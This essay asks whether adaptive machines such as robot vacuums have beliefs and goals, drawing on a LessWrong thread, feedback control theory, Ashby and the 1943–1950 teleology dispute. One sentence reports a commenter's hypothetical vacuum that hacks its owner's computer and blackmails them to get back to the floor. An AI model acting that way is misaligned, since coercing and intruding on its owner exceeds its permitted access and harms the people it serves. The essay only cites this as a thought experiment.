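# Does a robot that adapts to obstacles have beliefs and goals?

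## The robot vacuum case and the terms needed to judge it

People explain one another's behaviour by beliefs and desires. They might say that a woman took an umbrella because she thought it would rain and did not want to get wet. They often explain machines the same way, and philosophers of mind disagree about when, if ever, such an explanation is correct. Robot vacuums are a convenient case because they are simple enough for an engineer to say exactly what happens inside them, but they still get around chair legs and clean the floor as if they wanted it clean and knew something about the room.

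A simple robot vacuum has fixed responses, such as turning when an obstacle presses its bumper. If someone picks it up while it is running and holds it in the air, its wheels and brushes keep moving until the battery runs down. Perhaps it lacks only a sensor, and adding one would fix the problem. But it may lack any grasp of what it is doing and whether the work is succeeding, and it is much less clear what one would have to add to provide that.

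### The 2009 thread

The lifted vacuum comes from a discussion on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. Wei Dai (2009), in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, asked why human preferences divide into beliefs and values. Expected utility theory, the standard mathematical account of rational choice, makes this division. A probability distribution represents the beliefs, a utility function (a number for how good each outcome would be) represents the values, and the agent takes the action with the highest probability-weighted utility. But one can also write the same preferences with two probability functions, mixed so that neither is clearly "the beliefs". Wei Dai therefore wondered whether the division might be a by-product of human evolution rather than something all rational minds share.

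A commenter named SforSingularity offered the Roomba, iRobot's robot vacuum, as a possible mind without the division. SforSingularity argued that the Roomba processes signals but has no real values, and that if its wheels were lifted off the ground, it would carry on as if it were still cleaning a room.

DanArmak, another commenter, thought that this proved nothing, since every mind copes with only a limited range of circumstances. In DanArmak's example, someone hires you by email to look for misprints in an encyclopedia, but the employer has used a false name, reads none of your reports and will never pay. Your work is as useless as the vacuum's spinning of its wheels, yet you plainly have beliefs and goals. That seems right as far as it goes, because false beliefs also produce wasted effort, so wasted effort cannot show that beliefs are absent. SforSingularity replied that if you were told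 about the fraud, you would check, change your mind and stop, whereas telling the vacuum that it is in mid-air would change nothing. A third commenter, Alicorn, answered that vacuums do not understand English, but that a programmer could make one treat the signals it gets in mid-air differently.

This exchange led to a comparison of three machines. SforSingularity insisted that the simple vacuum already described does not even "recognize" a wall, but just turns when a signal arrives from the front sensor. The sensor-added vacuum (the thread's "betterRoomba") is DanArmak's reading of Alicorn's suggestion. It has an additional sensor that measures the force on the wheels, and an additional fixed response that stops the machine when the wheels meet no resistance. DanArmak saw no beliefs or desires in that. SforSingularity imagined the third machine, the hypothesis-testing vacuum (the "superRoomba").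 Its wheels give it evidence that it is cleaning, but it considers the possibility that someone has hung it in the air and tests this, for instance by calculating how its inertial readings should differ between hanging and standing. If necessary, it hacks into its owner's computer and uses blackmail to get back to the floor.

Holding a machine in the air does not distinguish the last two very well, because the cheap extra sensor handles that trick perfectly. SforSingularity at first said the difference was that the hypothesis-testing vacuum has a model of the world, with itself in it, and the simple vacuum has none. SilasBarta, a commenter who had been through earlier disputes on the forum over the word "model", complained about its return, and SforSingularity rewrote the comment around outcomes instead. The new version considers a whole collection of tricks that the designers did not have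 in mind. If someone replaces the suction unit with a can of black spray paint, the simple vacuum leaves a black floor. If it runs on a surface that produces dirt when touched, it leaves the floor dirtier than before. The hypothesis-testing vacuum eventually works out what has changed and adapts its strategy, so the floor ends up clean whichever trick is used. SilasBarta restated the criterion as "the extent to which the mechanism screens off environment disturbances from the final result", or roughly, how far the result stops depending on those disturbances.

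SilasBarta also pointed out that SforSingularity had used this criterion interchangeably with a different one, whether the machine has a concept of failing to achieve its goals. Anyone can see whether the floor is clean, but a clean floor is at best evidence about whether the machine's internal workings include such a concept.

The most awkward objection also came from SforSingularity. We can imagine a continuous series of ever better vacuums, so having beliefs and values seems to be a matter of degree rather than yes or no. The first vacuum might have only the wheel sensor, the next might add a detector for paint, and the one after that a detector for strange flooring. Each addition prevents one more trick from fooling the vacuum, but each is a fixed response of the kind that DanArmak did not see as belief. If no single addition gives the vacuum beliefs, it is hard to say where the most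 advanced one gets them.

The series shows that the criterion comes in degrees, but it leaves open whether belief comes in the same degrees. Performance can rise smoothly without the mechanism changing smoothly. A vacuum with ten thousand fixed responses can handle ten thousand tricks but may fail on the next, whereas the hypothesis-testing vacuum has a procedure for tricks that nobody listed. The two could still score the same on any finite set of tests.

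SilasBarta also worried that one can describe anything, even a pebble, in terms of what it could and should do. SforSingularity answered that the criterion separates a pebble bouncing around from the hypothesis-testing vacuum. It does, but it also separates the pebble from a thermostat, which has a much weaker claim to beliefs than the vacuum.

### The parts of a feedback loop

A thermostat works by feedback control, which means it measures the difference between current conditions and a set value and acts to reduce it. *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of an engineering textbook, uses the example of a house with a gas furnace. A sensor in the thermostat measures the room's temperature, which is the sensed value. The owner picks the set value (also called the "setpoint" or "reference"). The controller calculates the difference between the two, called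 the error signal. If the room is too cold, the controller opens the gas valve and the furnace heats the house. The output is the resulting temperature. A disturbance is anything other than the machine's own action that affects the output. In a house, this is mainly heat escaping through the walls and roof, which wind and open doors increase.

Suppose it is 50°F outside and the thermostat's setting rises from 55°F to 65°F at six in the morning. The furnace lights and runs until the room is slightly warmer than 65°F, then shuts off. When the room cools to slightly below 65°F, the furnace lights again, and the cycle repeats all day. If somebody leaves a door open, the room cools faster and the furnace comes on sooner, even though the thermostat has no door sensor. The furnace must be powerful enough to heat the room faster than it loses heat on the worst day of the year.

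A second example in the same chapter, a car's cruise control, puts numbers on the benefit. On this car one degree of throttle adds 10 mph, and each 1% of uphill grade takes away 5 mph. With throttle angle *u* and grade *w*, the speed is

*y* = 10*u* − 5*w*.

An open-loop controller, meaning one without feedback, makes no use of the speedometer. It sets the throttle to a tenth of the desired speed *r*, which gives *y* = *r* − 5*w*, so a car set to 65 mph climbs a 1% hill at 60. A feedback controller can instead set the throttle to ten times the error, *u* = 10(*r* − *y*). Substituting this into the car's equation gives 101*y* = 100*r* − 5*w*, or

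*y* = (100/101)*r* − (5/101)*w*.

The same hill now slows the car by about 0.05 mph instead of 5. A small drawback is that the car runs about 0.6 mph below the set speed even on level ground. The controller gets information about the hill only through the car's speed, so it would respond the same way to a headwind that slowed the car by the same amount.

Feedback stabilizes whatever the sensor measures, which may not be what the owner cares about. If the thermostat is in a living room beside a fire, a person working in the study will be cold while the thermostat registers no error. The controlled variable is the quantity that a machine in fact holds near a set value, whatever its designer intended. Here it is the temperature at one spot on the living room wall.

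These terms give a first answer to the question about the lifted vacuum. The simple vacuum has no feedback loop for the cleanliness of the floor. It does not measure how clean the floor is and has no set value to compare a measurement with, so it produces no error signal when spray paint replaces the suction or when the floor disappears. The vacuum with added sensors sensibly stops its wheels in the air, but this does not give it a feedback loop for cleanliness either.

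### Belief and desire

A thermostat has a temperature reading that changes to match the room and a set temperature that the room is brought to match. Philosophers distinguish belief from desire by a similar contrast, which they usually explain with a story from Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention*. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may end up identical, but Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, explains that when list and basket disagree, the detective changes his list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket.

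This difference is called "direction of fit". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is supposed to fit the world, and is true or false depending on whether it does. The world is supposed to fit a desire, which is satisfied or unsatisfied. Neither explains action alone. If Jay wants to avoid Sally and believes she will be at the party, we expect him to stay away. If he has the same belief but wants to see her, we expect him to go. A belief, then, is a state that is meant to fit the world, a desire or goal is a state that the world is meant to fit, and the two guide action together.

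Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, argue against using direction of fit to distinguish beliefs from desires. They cite the usual formula, that beliefs "aim to track the world" while desires aim to impose themselves on it. Aiming at something is already very close to desiring it, so a definition in terms of aims assumes much of what we wanted to find out about the vacuum. It is safer to ask which changes, and by what route, when the state and the world disagree, because an engineer could check that.

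Even a thermostat passes this version of the test. Its reading changes to match the room's temperature, and it runs the furnace to bring the room to the set value. We could call the reading a belief and the set value a desire, as some people would. But Jay's belief about the party can serve many different desires, since he might use it to avoid Sally, meet her, or warn a friend. The thermostat uses its reading only to calculate the difference from the set value.

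A commenter on Wei Dai's post considered an even simpler system, a weight on a spring with a damper to slow its motion. When the weight is moved away from its resting point, the force of the spring carries the information that the weight is out of place, and the same force pushes it back. Whatever might count as the belief is therefore also whatever might count as the value, and the commenter concluded that the two are fully mixed. The commenter left open at what stage between a spring and an intelligent agent they begin to separate. The example is troublesome for the proposed criterion because the resting point is itself well protected, since the weight returns to it after a temporary push.

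These definitions don't mention consciousness. SforSingularity suspected a connection, hypothesizing that consciousness evolved so that we could survey our goals and our progress towards them. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers disagree about whether a mental state must be at least potentially conscious. One can ask whether a vacuum has beliefs without deciding whether it feels anything.

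### The inference from a clean floor to a mind

The case for the hypothesis-testing vacuum comes down to three steps:

1. The machine protects an outcome from disturbances: the floor ends up clean whatever anyone does to the machine or the room.
2. So the machine has a model, something inside it that stands for its surroundings.
3. So the machine has beliefs and desires.

Nobody in the thread wrote out these steps, but SforSingularity's reasoning makes sense only if something like them holds. SforSingularity first treated the presence of a model as a mark of a machine that has beliefs and values, then replaced it with the steadiness of the result.

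Each of them can fail even if the others hold. The first is a factual claim about a particular machine, and it may be false, or true of some outcome other than the clean floor, as with the thermostat beside the fire. The move to a model is doubtful because the cruise control holds its speed on hills even though nothing in it obviously represents a hill. However, what counts as a model is disputed. A machine can also have a model without having desires. A weather-forecasting program contains an elaborate model of the atmosphere but has no desire for rain or dry weather.

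The tests follow the same order. The first step is to measure how much the outcome varies with disturbances and find out which outcome the machine itself holds steady. Looking inside the machine for a model, and for a belief that is separate from any desire, is worthwhile only after that. The last step is to choose a standard of attribution, which is a rule for when it is correct to say that a system has beliefs and desires. Two people who agree on every measurement may still disagree about this rule.

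## Measuring how well an outcome is protected from disturbances

The idea behind the thread's criterion is more than a century old. In *The Principles of Psychology*, first published in 1890, James (1918) compared Romeo with iron filings. The filings fly to a nearby magnet, but if a card covers the magnet, they press against the card and never go round its edge. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet when nothing is in the way, but if there is a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another route. His end is fixed and he can vary his path indefinitely, whereas the filings' path is fixed and it depends on accidents whether they reach the magnet. James took the pursuit of ends through a choice of means to be the mark of a mind.

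James also described experiments that altered the animal instead of its surroundings. If an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If that foot is then amputated, the frog will often use the left one. Two earlier writers, Pflüger and Lewes, argued that mere machinery could not do this, since pulling the trigger for one barrel of a gun does not fire the other barrel when the first is empty. Replacing a vacuum's suction unit with a can of paint is a test of the same kind, and a frog without a brain does better on such tests than the simple vacuum does. Yet few people would say that the frog believes there is acid on its knee. We need a way to measure how well a given thing does on these tests before we ask what success proves.

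### What screens off what

SilasBarta asked how far the mechanism "screens off" disturbances from the result, a term that comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. An event C screens off A from B if

*p*(A and B | C) = *p*(A | C) × *p*(B | C),

where the upright bar means "given". Once you know that C has happened, learning B tells you nothing more about A.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) describes Reichenbach's example of a theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady usually eat together. The food is bad one night in ten. Each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill after bad food and a 10% chance otherwise. The leading man is ill on 17% of all nights, but on 43% of the nights when the leading lady is ill, because her illness is evidence of bad food. The state of the food screens off one illness from the other, meaning that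 once you know whether the food was bad, learning that she is ill doesn't change his chance of illness, which is 80% if the food was bad and 10% if it was fine.

For a robot vacuum, A would be the state of the floor and B the disturbance, but it is not obvious what C would be. C has to be a fact about the mechanism, because we can't take an object itself as given. The two natural candidates are what the mechanism is doing at the moment and the fact that it is running.

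Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a controller simple enough to check both. It has a set value *R*, a sensed value *P* and an output *O*, and a disturbance *D* acts on it from outside:

d*O*/d*t* = *k*(*R* − *P*)

*P* = *O* + *D*

The first equation describes the controller. While the sensed value is too low, the output keeps rising, at a rate proportional to the error signal, and it stops changing only when the error is zero. Engineers call this an integrating controller because its output accumulates past errors. The second equation describes the environment, where the output and the disturbance simply add together. The gain, *k*, determines how fast the controller reacts. Kennaway set it to 100, which lets the controller settle in about a hundredth of a second, and kept *R* at 0. The disturbance wandered up and down at random, changing smoothly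 over about a second. A run of 1,000 simulated seconds gave these correlations:

| Pair of quantities | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Output and disturbance | −0.999 |
| Output and sensed value | 0.002 |
| Sensed value and disturbance | 0.043 |

Two unrelated signals of this kind often have a correlation of a few hundredths by chance, so Kennaway treats any correlation weaker than about 0.05 as zero. The output moves almost exactly opposite to the disturbance, while the sensed value has no detectable correlation with either, even though only those two affect it. The disturbance varied 23.2 times as much as the error, a figure Kennaway calls the disturbance rejection ratio.

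Suppose the candidate for C is the output, and we know that at some moment *O* is −0.7. Then *P* = *D* − 0.7, so any difference in *D* makes an equal difference to *P*. Given the output, the sensed value depends completely on the disturbance, which is the opposite of screening off. The same happens if someone jams the output at −0.7. Every later change in the disturbance then changes the sensed value by the same amount, because the controller can protect the sensed value only by changing its output.

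The other candidate, whether the controller is running, does better. While it is running, the disturbance *D* provides almost no information about the sensed value *P*, but when it is off and the output stays at zero, *P* equals *D*. Reichenbach's definition of a common cause requires independence both when C is present and when it is absent, as with the good and the bad food, and here it holds only when the controller is running. So "screens off" is a loose description. SilasBarta needed only the more modest claim that the result is nearly independent of the disturbance, given that the machine is running.

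A correlation near zero does not show that two quantities are nearly independent. Kennaway proves that a quantity that stays within bounds has zero correlation with its own rate of change, although the first completely determines the second. In the controller, when the disturbance changes slowly, the sensed value *P* is approximately the disturbance's rate of change divided by *k*, so someone who measured *P* precisely enough could reconstruct how the disturbance had been changing. The controller greatly reduces the disturbance's effect on *P* but does not eliminate it, so the ratio of 23.2 is a better measure of its performance than the correlation of 0.043.

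### Slow and fast disturbances

The ratio depends heavily on how fast the disturbance changes, and for this controller we can calculate by how much. With *R* = 0, the two equations combine into

d*P*/d*t* + *kP* = d*D*/d*t*.

Suppose that the disturbance is a regular wave of height *d*, and that *ω* is its speed in radians per second (one full cycle is 2π radians). The sensed value then settles into a wave of the same speed with some other height, *p*. On the left of the equation, the first term is a wave of height *ωp* and the second a wave of height *kp*. The two are a quarter of a cycle apart, so their heights combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle, giving *p*√(*ω*² + *k*²). On the right is a wave of height *ωd*. The two sides must match, so

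|*P*/*D*| = *p*/*d* = *ω*/√(*ω*² + *k*²).

At *k* = 100, the controller reduces a disturbance that cycles once every ten seconds (*ω* ≈ 0.63) to 0.6% of its original size. It reduces one that cycles once per second to about 6%. At *ω* = 100, or roughly sixteen cycles per second, 71% of the disturbance remains. At *ω* = 1,000, 99.5% remains, so the controller has almost no effect.

This fraction already includes a comparison with the machine switched off, since *P* would then equal *D* and the fraction would be 1. Control engineers use the same comparison for feedback loops in general. Johansson's lecture notes in *EL2520 Control Theory and Practice* divide a disturbance's effect with feedback by its effect without, and point out that feedback amplifies the disturbance wherever the result is above 1. Kennaway's loop never amplifies disturbances as it stands, but it would with a small delay.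 If the output took five thousandths of a second to reach the sensed value, a disturbance at *ω* = 200 would come through about 1.6 times as large as with the controller off, because the disturbance would have changed by the time each correction arrived.

Machines mostly face slow disturbances, according to notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, so the weakness against fast ones often matters little in practice. Engineers give the limit as a bandwidth. *Limitations for SISO systems*, a set of notes on loops with one input and one output, defines the bandwidth as the frequency up to which the fraction stays below about 0.7. For Kennaway's loop, the bandwidth is *ω* = *k*.

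So the figure of 23.2 describes this controller with disturbances that take about a second to change. When Kennaway reduced the gain to 1 and made the disturbance change in a tenth of a second, ten times faster than the controller could respond, the output no longer tracked the disturbance at all. Someone who tested only that combination would have concluded there was no controller.

### "Pressure" and the comparison with a machine that is off

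SforSingularity had proposed a different measure, the "pressure" a vacuum applies to its environment, defined as the change in the room's final state for each additional unit of time the vacuum runs. SforSingularity suggested that the simple vacuum's pressure varies a lot depending on which trick someone plays on it, while the hypothesis-testing vacuum's varies much less.

This measure fails for objects that do nothing. A brick left on the floor never changes the room, so its pressure is zero under every trick and does not vary. A brick, or a vacuum that is switched off, therefore scores better than any running vacuum.

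The measure also scores the wrong thing in machines that do work. Imagine a vacuum that always picks up exactly one gram of dirt per minute and runs for 20 minutes. It cleans a floor with 20 grams of dirt, but if spilled cereal brings the total to 60 grams, it leaves 40. Its pressure is perfectly steady, yet it doesn't protect the floor from the extra dirt. To get both floors clean, it would have to remove three times as much dirt from the second, so its pressure would have to vary. The sensed value in Kennaway's controller stayed steady because the controller's output varied as much as the disturbance did.

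A better measure is how much the final state itself varies with disturbances when the machine is off, divided by how much it varies when the machine is running. This protection ratio is 1 for the brick, which means no protection, and 23.2 for Kennaway's controller.

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, one of the founding texts on control in machines and animals, Ashby (1956) imagined a buyer who makes much the same measurement. To choose between two water-baths with thermostats, the buyer exposes both to similar disturbances for a day. Bath A's temperature record shows when the heat and cold arrived, but bath B's doesn't, so the buyer chooses B. Ashby also required the steady temperature to be the desired one. A vacuum that left every floor equally black would have a high protection ratio, but for the wrong outcome.

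"Off" should mean that the regulator's output is held fixed. For a car with cruise control, the useful comparison is with the same car at a fixed throttle. If we switched off the whole car, it would stand still on every gentle hill, and its speed would be perfectly steady at zero. Ashby likewise described a regulator that "does nothing" as one that keeps to a single value. For a water-bath or a vacuum, this is usually the same as switching it off.

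### Balls, nails and capacitors

The comparison with "off" rules out the brick, but not the nail. A picture frame nailed to a wall at all four corners doesn't move when people bump into it, and without the nails it would soon be crooked, so the nails protect its position very well. A ball at the bottom of a bowl is also well protected, since it rolls back after a push. So is the weight on a spring that one commenter mentioned in the thread. Ashby put such cases at one end of a range, with a tortoise's shell as the example. At the other end he put a fencer without armour, who also keeps the body intact but has to watch the opponent and parry each attack to do so.

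To exclude the nail, Kennaway said that a control system draws on a source of energy to keep its variable at the set value. This is true of thermostats and cruise controls, but energy use is an odd criterion. An electromagnet that holds a door shut uses electricity all day, but like the nail, it isn't a control system, because it has no sensor and pulls equally hard whether or not someone is pushing on the door.

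Kennaway also points out that the two kinds of system respond differently to a steady push. A ball in a bowl moves up the side until gravity balances the push, and stays there for as long as the push lasts. The nail moves too, though much less. But an integrating controller keeps changing its output until the error is gone. Kennaway says that a steady error of zero, or very nearly zero, is almost the defining characteristic of control systems.

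However, requiring zero error would make the definition too narrow. The cruise control runs slightly slower for as long as a hill lasts, yet it is clearly a control system. Another of Kennaway's examples, a controller whose output is proportional to the error, also has a small error that never goes away. Requiring only "very nearly zero" error would make the definition too broad, because a strong enough nail would then count as a control system.

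Zero error also lets in too much, as a circuit with no power supply of its own shows. Connect a capacitor and a resistor in series across a varying voltage, *D*, and call the voltage across the resistor *P*. The rest of *D* is across the capacitor. If *O* stands for the capacitor's voltage with its sign reversed, then *P* = *O* + *D*. The current through the resistor is *P* divided by the resistance *r*, and this current charges the capacitor, of capacitance *c*, so that

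d*O*/d*t* = −*P*/(*rc*).

These are Kennaway's equations for the integrating controller, with *R* = 0 and *k* = 1/(*rc*). A 10,000-ohm resistor and a one-microfarad capacitor give *k* = 100. With the same disturbance, the circuit would have the same three correlations and the same rejection ratio of 23.2, and its steady error would be zero.

So no measurement of *P* and *D* alone can distinguish the powered controller from the two passive components. That would take another test, such as trying to change the set value. Kennaway's controller can hold *P* at 3 as easily as at 0 if someone changes *R*, but the circuit has no *R*, so someone would have to add a battery. The protection ratio does not include this difference in how the devices work.

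In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint instead considered the machine and its surroundings together. He defines an optimizing system as one that has a small set of target configurations, moves towards them from a larger set of starting configurations (the "basin of attraction"), and keeps moving towards them when perturbed on the way. This excludes a rock on a beach, which stays in one piece but doesn't reach that state from other configurations. It also excludes a bottle cap, which keeps water in, because a water molecule moved outside has no tendency to go back. The nailed picture fails for the same reason, since it stays on the floor if someone tears it off the wall. A satellite fails because a small push leaves it in a new orbit.

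However, the ball in a valley passes this test, and the electrical circuit would too. *Defining optimization*, a later discussion of such definitions, lists simple attractors like these among its difficult cases. Most definitions count them as optimization, even though people are interested in optimization because it is unusual or impressive, which a ball rolling downhill is not.

Flint accepted the ball example and treated the difference as one of degree. Suppose a robot in the valley has the goal of getting the ball to the bottom. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, the ball would stop there on its own, but the robot can lift it over. James's examples of the card and Romeo's wall show the same contrast. The ball alone and the ball with the robot might protect the outcome equally well against a push of a given size, but the robot handles more kinds of interference. Flint therefore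 measures robustness by how many kinds of disturbance a system can withstand and how large a disturbance of each kind it can withstand. Adding the robot also creates new weak points, since one changed bit in its memory could stop it or make it carry the ball to the top.

Flint's proposal seems the best of these remedies because it does not draw a sharp line where there is none. It does not establish whether the ball, the robot or anything else has beliefs, but it suggests what to measure. A protection ratio for one kind of disturbance shows little about the difference between a nail and Romeo, so we should look at how many kinds of disturbance the outcome survives.

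### How many responses a machine needs

Ashby used a simple game to derive a limit on how well an outcome can be protected from disturbances. One player, the disturbance, chooses a row of the table below. The other player, the regulator, sees the choice and picks a column. The outcome is the letter where the row and column meet, and the regulator wins if it is *a*.

| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
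|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *b* | *a* | *c* |
| 2 | *a* | *c* | *b* |
| 3 | *c* | *b* | *a* |

The regulator can always get the winning outcome, *a*, by answering disturbance 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. If it can only use α, the outcomes are *b*, *a* and *c*, so they vary as much as the disturbances do. With two responses, it can get *a* for at most two of the three disturbances.

The general rule applies when any one response gives a different outcome for each disturbance, so that no letter appears twice in a column. Each outcome can then occur at most once per response. With *m* disturbances and *n* responses, at most *n* disturbances can end in the same outcome, so there must be at least *m*/*n* different outcomes. For example, nine disturbances and three responses leave at least three outcomes. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. If we measure variety by the logarithm of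 the number of possibilities, the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the responses.

This explains why the simple vacuum fails with the paint can. It does exactly the same thing with a paint can as with a suction unit, but the effect on the floor is different. Carrying out its usual routine better would not help. It needs a different action, and something that triggers that action when the paint can is there.

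The law is less general than its name suggests. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls it a limited tautology and warns that engineers who take it for an empirical truth may miss other ways to design a controller. Ashby had already said that it was a theorem about rectangular tables and did not depend on experiment. Experiments are needed to determine whether a real situation fits the table. Often it doesn't, because one response has the same effect on many disturbances. For this case, Ashby gave a second version of the law, which subtracts an allowance for the variety that is blocked when the regulator does nothing. A tortoise's shell, for example, can make this allowance very large. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* adds the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements, yet finds food and avoids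 poisons in quite a complicated environment.

The law of requisite variety also covers only how many responses a machine has, not how it produces them. Kennaway's controller generates an unlimited number of possible outputs from a single line of algebra. The law can therefore show that a machine has too few responses to protect the floor, but not that a machine with enough of them works anything out.

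### Choosing the disturbances

A protection ratio depends on which disturbances were tried. The table below shows made-up results for five disturbances, each tried separately on the three vacuums from the thread and on a vacuum that stays switched off. Each entry gives the grams of dirt on the floor after an hour, counting paint as dirt. The vacuum with the added sensor restarts when it is back on the floor.

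| Trick (invented trial) | Switched off | Simple | Sensor-added | Hypothesis-testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chairs moved around | 20 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cereal spilled on the floor | 60 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Vacuum held in the air until a battery in use would run out | 20 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Paint can in place of the suction unit | 20 | 70 | 70 | 4 |
| Floor that sheds dirt when touched | 20 | 45 | 45 | 3 |

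Variation here is measured as the difference between the dirtiest and the cleanest result. If the trial includes only the chairs and the cereal, the results differ by 40 grams with the vacuum off and by 2 grams with any of the three running. All three then have a protection ratio of 20, and the trial gives no reason to think any of them is cleverer than the others. Adding the third trick reduces the simple vacuum's ratio to 2.2 and leaves the other two at 20. With all five tricks, the hypothesis-testing vacuum's ratio is still 20, while the other two have ratios of about 0.6.

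A ratio below 1 means that the floor would be more predictable if nobody turned the vacuum on. This strange result arises because spilled cereal makes the floor dirtier whether or not the vacuum is running, while a paint can inside the vacuum does nothing when it is off. For tricks that interfere with the machine itself, like the amputation of the frog's foot, a better comparison is with a machine that carries on with its routine. The simple vacuum is close to this, and its results differ by 68 grams over the five tricks. With that as the baseline, the hypothesis-testing vacuum has a ratio of 34 and the sensor-added vacuum a ratio of 1.

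SforSingularity wanted tricks that the designers did not have in mind, because designers can add a fixed response for every trick they know about. In *Feedback is central to agency*, Flint makes a related point about self-driving cars. If a car only ever has to follow one exactly known route on an empty road, its engineers can program every turn in advance, and it will arrive without any sensors. It needs to respond to what it senses only when it has to handle a range of situations. If a trial covers too narrow a range, the programmed car and the responsive car will therefore look the same.

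But it is awkward for a measurement to depend on what the designers had in mind, because two identical vacuums would get different results if only one vacuum's designers had thought about paint cans. It would be more practical for someone who did not help design the machine to choose the tricks after it is finished. A machine could still succeed with a list of fixed responses, but this would become less likely with each new trick, especially if the tricks have little in common.

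The protection ratio also depends on how we weight the tricks. Some, such as a paint can inside the vacuum, hardly ever happen. If we weighted the tricks by how common they are in real homes, the simple vacuum would do nearly as well as the hypothesis-testing one, and that weighting is right for someone buying a vacuum. Someone asking whether the machine has beliefs has reason to give the rare tricks more weight, because ordinary engineering can handle the common ones. Neither weighting is wrong, but a protection ratio means little unless we know which one it uses.

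The tester must also choose how severe the disturbances should be. Kennaway advises anyone looking for a hidden control system to use disturbances of a size and speed that the system can handle, since otherwise there will be no control to see. This is good advice for detecting control, but using it to measure the extent of control would be circular, because a machine tested only on what it can handle will always do well. To measure the extent, the tester has to increase the disturbances until the machine fails. Every machine and every person will fail at some point, and this doesn't show that they lack the goal. Romeo could climb a garden wall but not a prison wall, and being stuck behind one would not have shown that he had stopped wanting to see Juliet. Reporting the point of failure for each kind of disturbance is more informative than averaging the results into a single score.

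## Finding which outcome the machine itself pursues

To measure how well a machine protects an outcome, we first have to choose the outcome. The trial with the five tricks measured grams of dirt on the floor, because that is what a vacuum's owner cares about. But a vacuum that does badly on that measure may still protect another outcome very well.

A LessWrong commenter described a Roomba with a sensor, apparently in its dust intake, that detected unusually dirty patches of floor. The vacuum kept cleaning such a patch until it was no longer filthy. But it could not sense whether the whole room was clean, so it kept going until it ran out of power or the owner turned it off. The commenter concluded that the machine's purpose was to remove heavy dirt, while the clean room was only the owner's purpose. A newer model might be able to detect that the room was clean and stop, if it combined the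 time since it last picked up dust with a method for covering the whole floor. The commenter thought that vacuum would have a clean room as its purpose.

Another commenter called this hair-splitting, arguing that the Roomba's goal is to clean floors because its designers wanted it to do that and it does. The commenter added that a Roomba can be good at cleaning a room without being able to sense that the room is clean.

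We need the designers' intentions to say when a machine is broken. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau notes that if a machine's goal were simply whatever state it keeps returning to, we would assign the wrong goal to a malfunctioning machine. If a faulty thermostat holds a house at 80°F when its dial is set to 65°F, most of us would say it is failing to hold 65°F, but on that view it is perfectly achieving a goal of 80°F.

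However, designers made brooms for the same purpose, and nobody thinks a broom has goals. A machine's purpose therefore can't be evidence that it has a goal of its own. It is also a poor guide to what the machine will do. For example, predicting how much gas the faulty thermostat will burn tonight requires using 80°F in the calculation. The Roomba's owner compared this to the distinction in biology between evolution, which favours animals that leave many descendants, and the animals, which just carry out the habits that evolution gave them.

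### The dispute of 1943 to 1950

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) argued that only some machines have purposes of their own. People design clocks for a purpose, but a clock's movement isn't directed towards any final condition. People use guns for a purpose, but they can also fire them at random. A target-seeking torpedo does have a purpose of its own, because pursuing the target is part of how it works.

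"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. It adds that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need feedback, meaning that signals from the goal must direct the behaviour at some point. A cat chasing a mouse gets these signals continuously and runs towards where the mouse will be. A frog strikes at a fly too fast to correct its movement by sight, so any signals it uses must come before the strike.

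Rosenblueth and colleagues applied all this by comparing what goes into an object with what comes out, so it did not matter whether the object was made of protein or metal. The philosopher Richard Taylor later noted that Perry (1917), in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, had already reviewed almost the same thesis, with some of the same examples, such as the thermostat. Perry provisionally used a different definition, under which an action is purposeful if it is determined by its agreement with what the agent expects.

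Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, found fault with most of the definitions in the 1943 paper. That paper counted any change of a thing relative to its surroundings as behaviour, so a still object would be behaving if other objects moved around it. It also never defined "correlation", and Taylor took the word in its ordinary sense of standing in some mutual relationship. Final conditions are then very easy to find, since a stone that rolls down a hill and stops against a fence has ended up in a definite spatial relationship with the fence.

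Taylor's most interesting objection was that people pursue goals that do not exist. Suppose someone gropes for matches in a dark, empty drawer. No signals can come from the matches, and the hand can't reach any correlation with them, but the search obviously has a purpose.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. Cziko, in *The Engineering of Purpose*, quotes their best-known example, a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis whether a human driver or sensors and mechanical controls steered the car. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that only living things can have purposes, but it doesn't help with the empty drawer. They also extended purposeful behaviour to passive objects such as a compass needle, which made the category less useful for picking out machines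 like the torpedo.

Taylor preferred to define purposeful behaviour as behaviour that results from a desire for something and a belief that the behaviour will help to get it. This definition covers the person searching the drawer, who believes that it contains matches. But we can't use it to judge a vacuum, because we are trying to find out whether the vacuum has beliefs and desires.

The feedback account can also explain the drawer case if we place the goal inside the searcher. The difference between holding no matches and holding some keeps the person searching, whether or not there are any matches in the house. Likewise, if someone sets a thermostat to 90°F and the furnace can only heat the house to 75°F, the furnace runs all day but the house never reaches 90°F. The thermostat compares signals from the room with a set value in the thermostat itself.

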